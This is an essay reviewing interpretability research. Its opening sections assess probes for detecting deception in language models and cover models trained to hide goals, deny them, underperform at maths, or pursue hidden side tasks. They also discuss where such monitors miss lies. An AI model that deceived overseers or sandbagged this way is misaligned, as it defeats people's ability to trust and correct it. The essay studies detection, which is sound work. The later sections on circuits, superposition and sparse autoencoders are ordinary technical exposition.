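A probe learns whatever feature best separates its training examples, and that feature may only accompany deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on entirely honest material, aiming to show that apparent success at detecting deception often comes from surface features. A probe may react to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play or negative sentiment even when the model is being honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes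 might respond to deception as a topic rather than to the model's own deception.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They tested eight earlier probes on the resulting falsehoods. Many failed, especially when the true and the false answer both appeared under the same character's instructions, so that the probe could no longer rely on the instructions to tell them apart.

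To find out why, the researchers designed tests that separated truth from other things a probe might track. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supply either the correct answer, 13, in round brackets or a wrong answer, 11, in square ones. The probe should favour 13 if it tracks truth and 11 if it tracks obedience. A similar test separated truth from how likely the model was to give an answer, and another separated it from what a character privately believed.

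All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with instructions. Better training data can therefore remove a confusion once someone has identified it.

### The shortage of known lies

It isn't obvious that a probe should flag the flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues count the character's claims as lies because the model contradicts them when it answers as its usual assistant self. Smith and colleagues are less sure that playing a part is deception. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing the agent's rigid posture and unblinking stare, as though it were writing a story, and a novelist who writes a lie for a character isn't trying to fool the reader.

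Other apparent lies may be closer to reflexes. An opossum plays dead without working out what the predator will think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Instructions can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they had great difficulty getting the model to admit otherwise and concluded that its claims to be Qwen were better described as sincere.

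Researchers can't calculate a detection rate without knowing which responses are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argued that the field lacked clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. Training a model to lie doesn't fully solve this, since researchers must still establish what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a method for proving that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detector. The test set can therefore include only lies that some method can expose.

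Smith and colleagues also ask whether a deceptive model must contain anything for a probe to find. In the easiest case, some feature is active whenever the model deceives, either as a cause of the deception or as a by-product. But a chess program can regularly play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without representing them internally, because it finds each move by searching through the possibilities. Deception might sometimes arise in the same way, and then there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on other lies to detect it.

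### Larger probes and hidden goals

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues took this approach in *Telling FIBS* (2026) and produced the best results so far. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation or, in some cases, a well-known fact. Their larger probes read six layers and many tokens at once.

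One test gave AI agents a hidden task to pursue alongside the user's job. After each action, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

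A second test, closer to what overseers want, used eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two models can deny the same goal in the same words, one truthfully and the other not, so nobody can tell the lie from the text alone. For five models, the probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. They scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths.

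These results are much better than the earlier ones, but the test was easier than it may sound, because the researchers kept only the lies that another AI could spot by reading the model's written reasoning, which they hid from the probes. More surprisingly, they did about as well without a probe, by asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. For these models, reading the internal activity added little to what the output probabilities revealed.

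The eighth model, built for the study, shows another limit. When its instructions identify the user as a business customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. With users on the free plan, it behaves normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user. If so, the probe may have been right about the model's belief, but an inspector who tested only the free plan would have missed the goal.

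### False alarms when deception is rare

Even a probe that performs as reported produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 responses, 100 of which are deceptive, using a probe that detects 96% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The probe flags 96 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its 1,095 alarms are correct.

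If *r* is the share of responses that are deceptive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

$$\frac{r d}{r d + (1 - r) f}$$

The table applies this formula to the same probe with different amounts of deception.

| Deceptive responses per 100,000 | Detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,600 | 900 | 91% |
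| 100 | 96 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |

The probe would still save a lot of work. In the middle row, people or a more expensive AI monitor could check 1,095 responses instead of 100,000 and still find nearly all the deception. But a single alarm would be weak evidence that the model had lied.

Agents make the problem worse because they act many times in one task. If a probe has a 1% chance of a false positive at each step and the errors are independent, it will flag about 39% of honest runs that last 50 steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that false positives could be a challenge in realistic use, even though they set their thresholds on the test data, which a developer can't do in advance.

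A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe had an excellent AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. The probe read the activity of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed records of what Gemini had done, so it was detecting deception by another agent, much like the neuron in Shah's example.

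### The verdict on self-revealing models

The forecast that a model's internal activity would reveal its deception has partly come true. Probes can detect many lies, including some that read exactly like honest answers, and they improved a great deal between 2025 and late 2026. They are not yet a general deception detector, because their success depends on the kind of lie, the role the model is playing and the choice of threshold.

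For the verdict to change to "borne out", a probe would have to catch lies that nobody had instructed or trained the model to tell, using a threshold fixed beforehand and raising few enough false alarms to be useful when deception is rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention recent incidents in which AI agents tried to mislead people. These could supply some of the missing test cases, but researchers would still have to establish what the agents believed at the time.

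## The 2020 circuits essay and its three claims about vision models

A probe tests for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Olah's team wanted to find out what a network contains without choosing properties first, by studying its neurons and weights one at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explained why they thought this could work. The essay appeared in March 2020, four months after Hubinger's post, and gave much more detailed evidence than the post had for the belief that people could one day understand a whole network.

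Olah and his co-authors made three claims:

- **Features.** Features are the basic units of neural networks, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. The simplest case is a single neuron.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them, and the ones the team studied often had fewer than a dozen features.
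- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

The team called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it was useful to state a strong version of an idea even if it might turn out to be wrong too. They also wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model", the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet).

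After thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, Chris Olah and his colleagues believed that the typical one was understandable, or that some other direction in the same layer was. Many researchers disagreed. Sceptics thought that image networks relied mostly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to see, and that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful.

### Seven tests of a curve detector

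The team chose curve detectors as its example for sceptics. Most researchers already accepted that early layers detect edges, but many doubted that neurons in later layers detect ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complicated than edges, and anyone can draw thousands of them for an experiment.

InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each has its own preferred orientation. Nobody trained the network to find curves. It learned to do so while learning to sort photographs into categories. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves:

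1. Feature visualization produces curves. The program changes the image only in ways that raise the neuron's activation, so whatever appears in the image helped cause the response.
2. The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. The neurons respond to artificial drawings of curves near the expected orientation, and don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
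4. When researchers rotate a photograph that excites one of the neurons, its activation falls and the activation of the next neuron in the family rises.
5. The weights leading into a neuron amount to a sensible method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that depend on curve detectors respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. A person who understands the method can set the weights by hand and get neurons that behave in much the same way.

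*Curve Detectors*, a longer article, examined one of the ten, neuron 379, in detail. The neuron was active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Without seeing how strongly each image had activated it, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing the wrong way. When the neuron responded strongly, the image was nearly always a curve.

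The weak responses were harder to explain. When the researchers weighted responses by their strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata could no longer tell faint ones from afterimages. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons had caused the responses and found subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. They suggested that neuron 379 was better than a person at spotting such curves. They may have been right, but the hand labels are a weaker check on the neuron if the researchers resolve disagreements in its favour.

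The artificial drawings gave cleaner results. Some raised a curve detector's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. But changes that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so a neuron can have a clear meaning and still be fragile.

### How to read the weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each neuron therefore produces a whole grid of activations, one for each position. If *e<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) is the activation of neuron *c* in the earlier layer at position (*x*, *y*), a curve detector's activation at that position is roughly:

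$$a(x,y) = f\left(b + \sum_{c}\sum_{i=-2}^{2}\sum_{j=-2}^{2} w_{c,i,j}\; e_c(x+i,\,y+j)\right)$$

For each earlier neuron *c*, the curve detector has 25 weights, which researchers can display as a five-by-five picture. Activity at a given spot excites the curve detector if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

Interpreting these pictures requires knowing what the earlier neurons detect. One of them is a simpler curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights from it to the later neuron form a curve, surrounded by small or negative weights, so the later neuron responds when small pieces of curve appear at the right places along a larger one. An earlier detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same curve.

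The formula is slightly simplified. InceptionV1 calculates these connections in two steps with a nonlinear function between them, but the team ignored the function and multiplied the two sets of weights together. They also left out many smaller weights whose purpose they didn't know.

In a more ambitious example spanning four layers, InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and right, and each set inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a dog's head facing either way. A cruder method that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout could also have worked, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced this circuit instead.

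An explanation of this kind predicts what will happen if someone edits the weights. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reported one such edit, in which removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

### Curve detectors written by hand

The most demanding of the seven tests was to rebuild the curve detectors from scratch. Olah wrote a short program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, using only the team's explanation of how the network builds curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the handmade neurons with the originals on artificial curves and found roughly the same responses across a range of sizes and orientations.

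Shah covered this work in the Alignment Newsletter, his regular summary of AI safety research. The circuit had about 50,000 parameters, and he thought rebuilding one that large was a good validation of the approach. He explained that it was possible because the ten detectors work in nearly the same way and differ mainly in orientation, so someone who understands one can understand the others by rotating it. Many of the neurons that feed into them have the same symmetry. By his account, this symmetry cut the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50.

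The copy captured the main idea of curve detection but could not handle variations in colour and texture as the original could. It therefore did not meet the standard Goh had set in 2019, which ruled out approximations. I still think it is the strongest evidence in the essay's favour, because a mistaken explanation would be unlikely to produce working neurons.

### How much of InceptionV1 the team explained

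In his 2020 talk, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". They understood about 80% of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, known as early vision. That is around 850 neurons, which means they understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. These were the researchers' own judgements, and some rested on much more work than others. A few neurons were the subject of entire articles, while others had received a few minutes' attention.

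Olah wrote on one of his slides that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network", and proposed a full explanation of InceptionV1 as a challenge for the field.

The main obstacle to understanding circuits was polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them could represent 25 different connections between meanings. The essay already attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition.

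Four years later, Gorton (2024) addressed this problem in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* by training sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Sparse autoencoders can identify features that don't correspond to single neurons.

Even the curve detectors, which Gorton thought were probably the best understood neurons in the network, turned out to be incomplete. *Zoom In* had described them as covering every orientation. The team later noticed two large gaps and some smaller ones, which it partly attributed to other neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton found that the network already detected curves in several of these gaps, using additional features that no single neuron represented.

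Gorton also examined one of the double curve neurons. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that responded to both. To test whether the double feature was an autoencoder error, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. In these, the double feature was weaker and the two single ones were stronger, which suggests that the network represents the two curves as separate features.

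Other neurons that had been hard to explain could also be broken down into separate features. One that the original team couldn't categorise contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complicated edges. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a detector for boundaries in general and one for furry boundaries.

Gorton called this "a very early report" and gave examples without trying to show that they were typical. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the method to five of the middle layers and found features for animals in particular poses and for particular kinds of dog. He traced one circuit from features for animals facing left or right to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. Like Gorton, he gave examples rather than a full catalogue, and he concluded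 that understanding the whole model would take more work.

The claim about features has been partly borne out. Researchers have found many understandable features in InceptionV1, and defining a feature as a direction was a good decision because the definition still made sense after single neurons had proved inadequate. But nobody has shown that the typical feature is understandable. Zimmermann and colleagues' tests on randomly chosen units give reason for doubt, since scores fell sharply once the images were less extreme. Some abilities also have no known feature. Shah noted that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a combination such as "California" plus "city".

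The claim about circuits has also proved partly right for vision models. Researchers can understand a small circuit well enough to predict the effect of an edit or to build a working copy. The essay suggested that, with enough effort, they could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. No one has done this for InceptionV1, the network the team studied most.

### High-low frequency detectors

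The evidence for universality was weaker from the start, and Olah and colleagues described it as anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features in several image networks, including AlexNet and some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They wanted to see the same features across several layers of many models, connected by the same pattern of weights.

They came closest with an unexpected feature, the high-low frequency detector. It responds to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other, as where the mesh of a microphone meets an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in InceptionV1. The previous layer has one group of neurons for fine textures and another for coarse ones. Each detector has positive weights from one group on one side and from the other group on the opposite side, and negative weights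 where the textures would be swapped. Later neurons use the result as evidence of a boundary between objects.

The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and another Inception model, they also checked how each network builds the detectors and found the same combination of fine and coarse textures. This meets much of the essay's standard, though only for one simple feature in networks of broadly similar design.

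*Zoom In* also raised the possibility that brains might contain the same features. Curve detectors were weak evidence for this, because neuroscientists already believed that animals had them. Finding a feature in an artificial network first and in a brain afterwards would be much more impressive. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate for this.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They showed each mouse 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of cells in its primary visual cortex, and trained an artificial network to predict each cell's response. They then used the network to design twenty images for each cell that should all excite it strongly but were as different from one another as possible.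 A similar method had revealed the fur detector in GoogLeNet.

Next, they showed the images to the same mice. On average, a cell responded to its twenty images 75% as strongly as it did to the single best one, while the predicted figure was 85%. The structure therefore seems to be a property of the cells, since images that only reflected an error in the artificial network would not have excited them.

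For many cells, the images had two parts. One part always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any patch of a particular texture. In 76.5% of cells, the changeable part had finer detail than the fixed part. When Ding and colleagues tested artificial boundaries on their model of the cells, 39.2% of the cells responded most to a boundary where only the fineness of the pattern changed. They wrote that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors.

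This is a success for the essay, with some qualifications. The mouse cells respond to many versions of a texture on one side but only to a specific pattern on the other, and the description of the artificial neurons doesn't include this difference. The researchers were looking for any kind of flexibility in the cells' responses and noted the resemblance in their discussion, so they weren't testing a prediction about high-low frequency detectors. The two groups also had some contact. *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, for discussing the essay's links to neuroscience.

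### Shared neurons in language models

Universality has fared worse for neurons in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They made the test as easy as they could, since neurons that don't recur between such similar models are unlikely to recur between models that differ more.

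The researchers ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and recorded every neuron's activation at each token. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations had the highest correlation with it. Some neurons will match fairly well by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from. To correct for this, they repeated the search using random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the best correlation from that search:

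$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here *m* runs over the four other models, *ρ* is the correlation with a real neuron and *ρ̄* is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that there was no principled threshold.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

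The few universal neurons were usually easy to understand. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, others to medical text or to any token that followed a comma. A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed such neurons through training. They appeared early, and more than 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Removing them made the models noticeably worse at predicting text.

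Models are also more alike in their large-scale structure. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that raise the probability of a related set of words become increasingly common from about halfway through each network. Near the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become much more common. This arrangement was the same in all five copies of GPT-2 and largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how four small models organise different kinds of token and found "an astonishing degree of universality" in the overall shape, although one region of the map, related to spacing, developed differently in two of the four.

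Models may share many features but spread them over their neurons in different ways, which a count of matching neurons would miss. Gurnee and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of networks, which found that they learned the same small set of directions overall but divided it among their neurons differently. But shared features may depend on a shared task. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary features instead of neurons and found that vision models trained for different objectives had learned meaningfully different features.

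The evidence therefore partly supports universality. It holds for some simple visual features, possibly including one in mice, and for the broad layout of language models. The essay's hope was something like a periodic table of features, which researchers could consult whenever they examined a new model. That would require most features to recur across models with different designs and training, and the evidence so far is far from showing that they do.

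### What replaces a picture when the input is text

Some methods that worked on InceptionV1 have no good equivalent for language models. Feature visualization depends on changing an image gradually, but text is made of separate tokens, and no token is halfway between "lemon" and "lawyer". A program can adjust the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any readable text.

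This deprived researchers of both a test of cause and effect and a convenient way to name neurons. Olah's team labelled each vision neuron with its generated image, much as a programmer gives a variable a meaningful name, and Shah found it "a bit shocking" how much this helped. For a language model, researchers have to collect passages that activate a neuron and guess what they have in common. Looking only at the strongest examples can be misleading, as other researchers described in 2021 for the language model BERT. Gorton avoided this problem in InceptionV1 by sampling images from every level of activation, and could also check against generated images.

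Gurnee and colleagues tried to replace guesswork with several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token as having some property or not, such as containing a digit or being a plural. It then measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_0^2 + \beta\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma^2}$$

In this formula, *β* is the share of tokens with the property, *σ*<sub>1</sub>² and *σ*<sub>0</sub>² are the variances of the activation among tokens with and without it, and *σ*² is the variance among all tokens. A score of 1 would mean that the label fully accounts for the neuron's activity. The method is objective, but it can only find properties that someone has thought to test. Neurons that respond to topics were especially hard to label, and many understandable ones still had no category. A list of tests drawn up in advance for InceptionV1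 would probably have left out high-low frequency detectors.

The symmetry that made the curve circuit manageable may not carry over to language models. Shah wondered in 2021 whether it was common in all networks trained on realistic tasks or "a special feature of vision". GPT-2 has families of neurons, including a universal neuron for each of 18 of the 26 letters. But a researcher can't work out the neuron for M by rotating the one for L, so understanding one member of the family saves less work than it does with curve detectors.

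Language models do have the advantage that their outputs are words. A researcher can multiply a neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that converts the model's final activity into token scores to see directly which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, presumably because they are often years. The method works best in late layers, where a neuron has few other ways to affect the output.

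Even in the last layer, a neuron's direct effect on token scores may not reveal its role. One such neuron in GPT-2 had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. The researchers worked out its role by raising its activation and watching the output. The ranking of possible next words hardly changed, but the probabilities became more even, so the neuron seemed to control how confident the model was.

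## The hope of separating neurons that carry several meanings

Polysemantic neurons, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, were the main difficulty that Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2020. Feature visualization for this neuron produced cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, so it wasn't detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars. A researcher could still list everything a polysemantic neuron responded to, but the weights between two such neurons were much harder to interpret.

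The essay suggested that researchers might "unfold" a trained network into pure features, or train networks that didn't mix meanings in the first place. It offered no worked-out method for either. It cited existing research on disentangling what networks represent, but said this mostly dealt with features people already knew about.

### Five features in two neurons

The same essay contained a clue about why networks mix features. In one of InceptionV1's middle layers, a neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and has no pure car neuron. The network had already separated cars from dogs before combining them, so the mixing can't simply be a failure to tell them apart.

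Olah and colleagues explained neurons that carry several meanings by superposition, in which each feature is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. For example, the activations of two neurons give a point on a plane, and each feature is a direction on that plane. If two features have perpendicular directions, a change in one has no effect on the other, but a plane can have at most two perpendicular directions.

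Five features, A to E, can share the plane if their directions point to successive corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read one feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that feature's value for the neuron and adds the results. When only one feature is active, at a strength of 1, this reading equals the cosine of the angle between the active feature and the one being read.

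| Feature | Reading when only A is active | Reading when A and C are active |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, B and E give false readings of 0.31. The later layer can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This leaves zero for every other feature and 0.69 for A, which larger weights can restore to 1. But when A and C are active together, the same procedure gives 0.31 for B and zero for A and C, the two features that are present. Superposition therefore works only if the features that share neurons rarely occur together.

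Larger layers have much less interference. Two directions chosen at random in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so they are within about two degrees of perpendicular. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

### When networks use superposition

Superposition was still a hypothesis in 2020. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested it on networks so small that the researchers knew every feature in advance. A program generated lists of *n* features. Each feature was zero with probability *S* and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze each list, *x*, into a shorter list of *m* numbers, *h*, and then restore the original:

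$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduced the squared error for every feature, multiplied by a number *I* for that feature's importance:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network stored the *m* most important features and dropped the rest, no matter how rarely the features were active. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were always active. As they became rarer, the network began storing extra features in overlapping directions. The least important ones overlapped first. Given two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the network arranged them in a pentagon.

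Storing one more feature reduces the error whenever that feature occurs, but it adds interference when other features occur. Rarer features occur together less often, so once features are rare enough, storing the extra one reduces the total error. In an experiment with two features and one dimension, the best solution switched abruptly from ignoring one feature to storing both with opposite signs. Elhage and colleagues found this encouraging because it suggested that researchers might be able to eliminate superposition, not merely reduce it.

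They also showed that a network can calculate with features in superposition. A network normally needs two neurons to compute the absolute value of one feature, so 40 neurons should be enough for 20 features. When the features were rare, a network with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of more than 40 features. Many neurons had one main feature and several weaker ones, so they would seem to represent a single feature to anyone who checked only their strongest activations.

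These results prove that superposition occurs in some networks, but they don't show how much of it occurs in useful ones. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would generalise, and suspected that some of the neat geometry was peculiar to their toy models. They had good reason to expect a lot of superposition in language models, which learn about many rare things. Some models had even learned about several of the paper's authors, who guessed that their names made up far less than one in a million tokens of text.

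The paper also explained why safety researchers would want a complete list of a model's features. Any model that understands the world will probably represent deception, so looking for a model without a deception feature would be pointless. It would be more useful to show that none of a model's deception features takes part in certain circuits, but that requires knowing all of its deception features.

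### Training without mixed neurons

Elhage and colleagues thought that researchers could probably train a network without superposition, but that it would perform much worse. Anthropic's researchers then spent a long time trying to do so. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that the approach did not work for language models, even as a research tool.

Researchers had trained networks to keep most neurons inactive, in the extreme case allowing only one to be active at a time. With only one active neuron, superposition is impossible because no feature can be a pattern across several neurons. Yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

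Bricken and colleagues explained this with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by its own token. The network's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token.

If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it has to guess among three tokens, so the average penalty is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. The penalty is then ln 2, or about 0.69, which is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

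The circuits essay had treated superposition as the cause of polysemantic neurons. The example shows that a neuron can have several meanings for another reason, so removing superposition isn't enough to fulfil the 2020 hope of separating them. This argument depends on the loss function used to train language models. A network trained on squared error may do equally well, or even better, with one meaning per neuron.

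Networks whose neurons carry fewer meanings, though still sometimes more than one, also remain possible. Elhage and colleagues suggested looking at mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and use only a few blocks for any given input. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so there is less need for each neuron to carry several meanings.

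### How a sparse autoencoder works

The other route is to leave the network as it is and look for its features afterwards. Researchers run the network on a large amount of text and record one layer's activity at each token as a list of numbers *x*. They then train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each *x* from a few entries in its dictionary.

The first half of the autoencoder is the encoder. It calculates how strongly each dictionary entry *i* is active:

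$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The second half, the decoder, stores a direction *d<sub>i</sub>* for every entry. It multiplies each direction by the entry's strength and adds up the results, along with a constant, to produce a reconstruction of the original activity:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The dictionary is the full set of directions. It usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, since the purpose is to recover features that outnumber the neurons. That alone would allow countless ways to build the same *x*. Training chooses among them by minimising the average of two terms:

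$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total activity, which pushes most entries to zero, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

In the pentagon, when A is active, the autoencoder can reproduce the activity exactly with either entry A at a strength of 1 or entries B and E at a strength of 1.62 each, because their sideways parts cancel out. The total activity is 1 in the first solution and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which matches the real feature.

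This process doesn't specify what an entry means, so a person or a language model afterwards reads passages that activate the entry and writes a label. Researchers can check the label with the prediction test that OpenAI used on GPT-2's neurons. They can also check whether the label matches the entry's effect on the network's output. This second check is valuable because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the output, so a match can't be a product of that training.

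### The first large test

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They recorded its activity on 8 billion tokens and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, focusing on one with 4,096.

Individual neurons responded to several unrelated kinds of text. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionary entries were much more specific. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. That share was 25% when the entry was barely active and 98% when it was strongly active. The closest matching neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

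The researchers had chosen this entry partly because Arabic is easy for a program to recognise. To find out what a typical entry was like, co-author Adam Jermyn rated 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which, looking at examples from every level of activity. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the dictionary entries and 0 for the neurons, which means Jermyn usually couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron.

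Ratings from one person who helped write the paper are weak evidence on their own, but an automatic test gave a similar result. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the label of a dictionary entry or neuron and predicted whether it made a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for dictionary entries and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

The researchers also tested whether the autoencoder was finding patterns in the text that had nothing to do with the network. They shuffled the network's weights and trained a new dictionary. Many of its entries responded to a single token wherever it appeared, and the rest made little sense, so the network's training must have created much of the structure that the original dictionary found.

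To measure how much of the layer's activity the dictionary captured, the researchers replaced that activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and let the network continue from there. With 4,096 entries, the reconstruction worsened the predictions 21% as much as deleting the layer's output did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 entries recovered 94.5%.

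Bricken and colleagues warned against reading these figures as the share of the network that people understand. They expected a long tail of features, so each further percentage point would need more entries than the last. A reconstruction can also be accurate even if people cannot interpret some of its entries.

Even so, Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, its post about the paper, that "for the first time" the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science". Olah, by then at Anthropic, was the paper's senior author. The post's forecast was bolder than the 2020 essay's, which expressed only the hope that a solution might exist.

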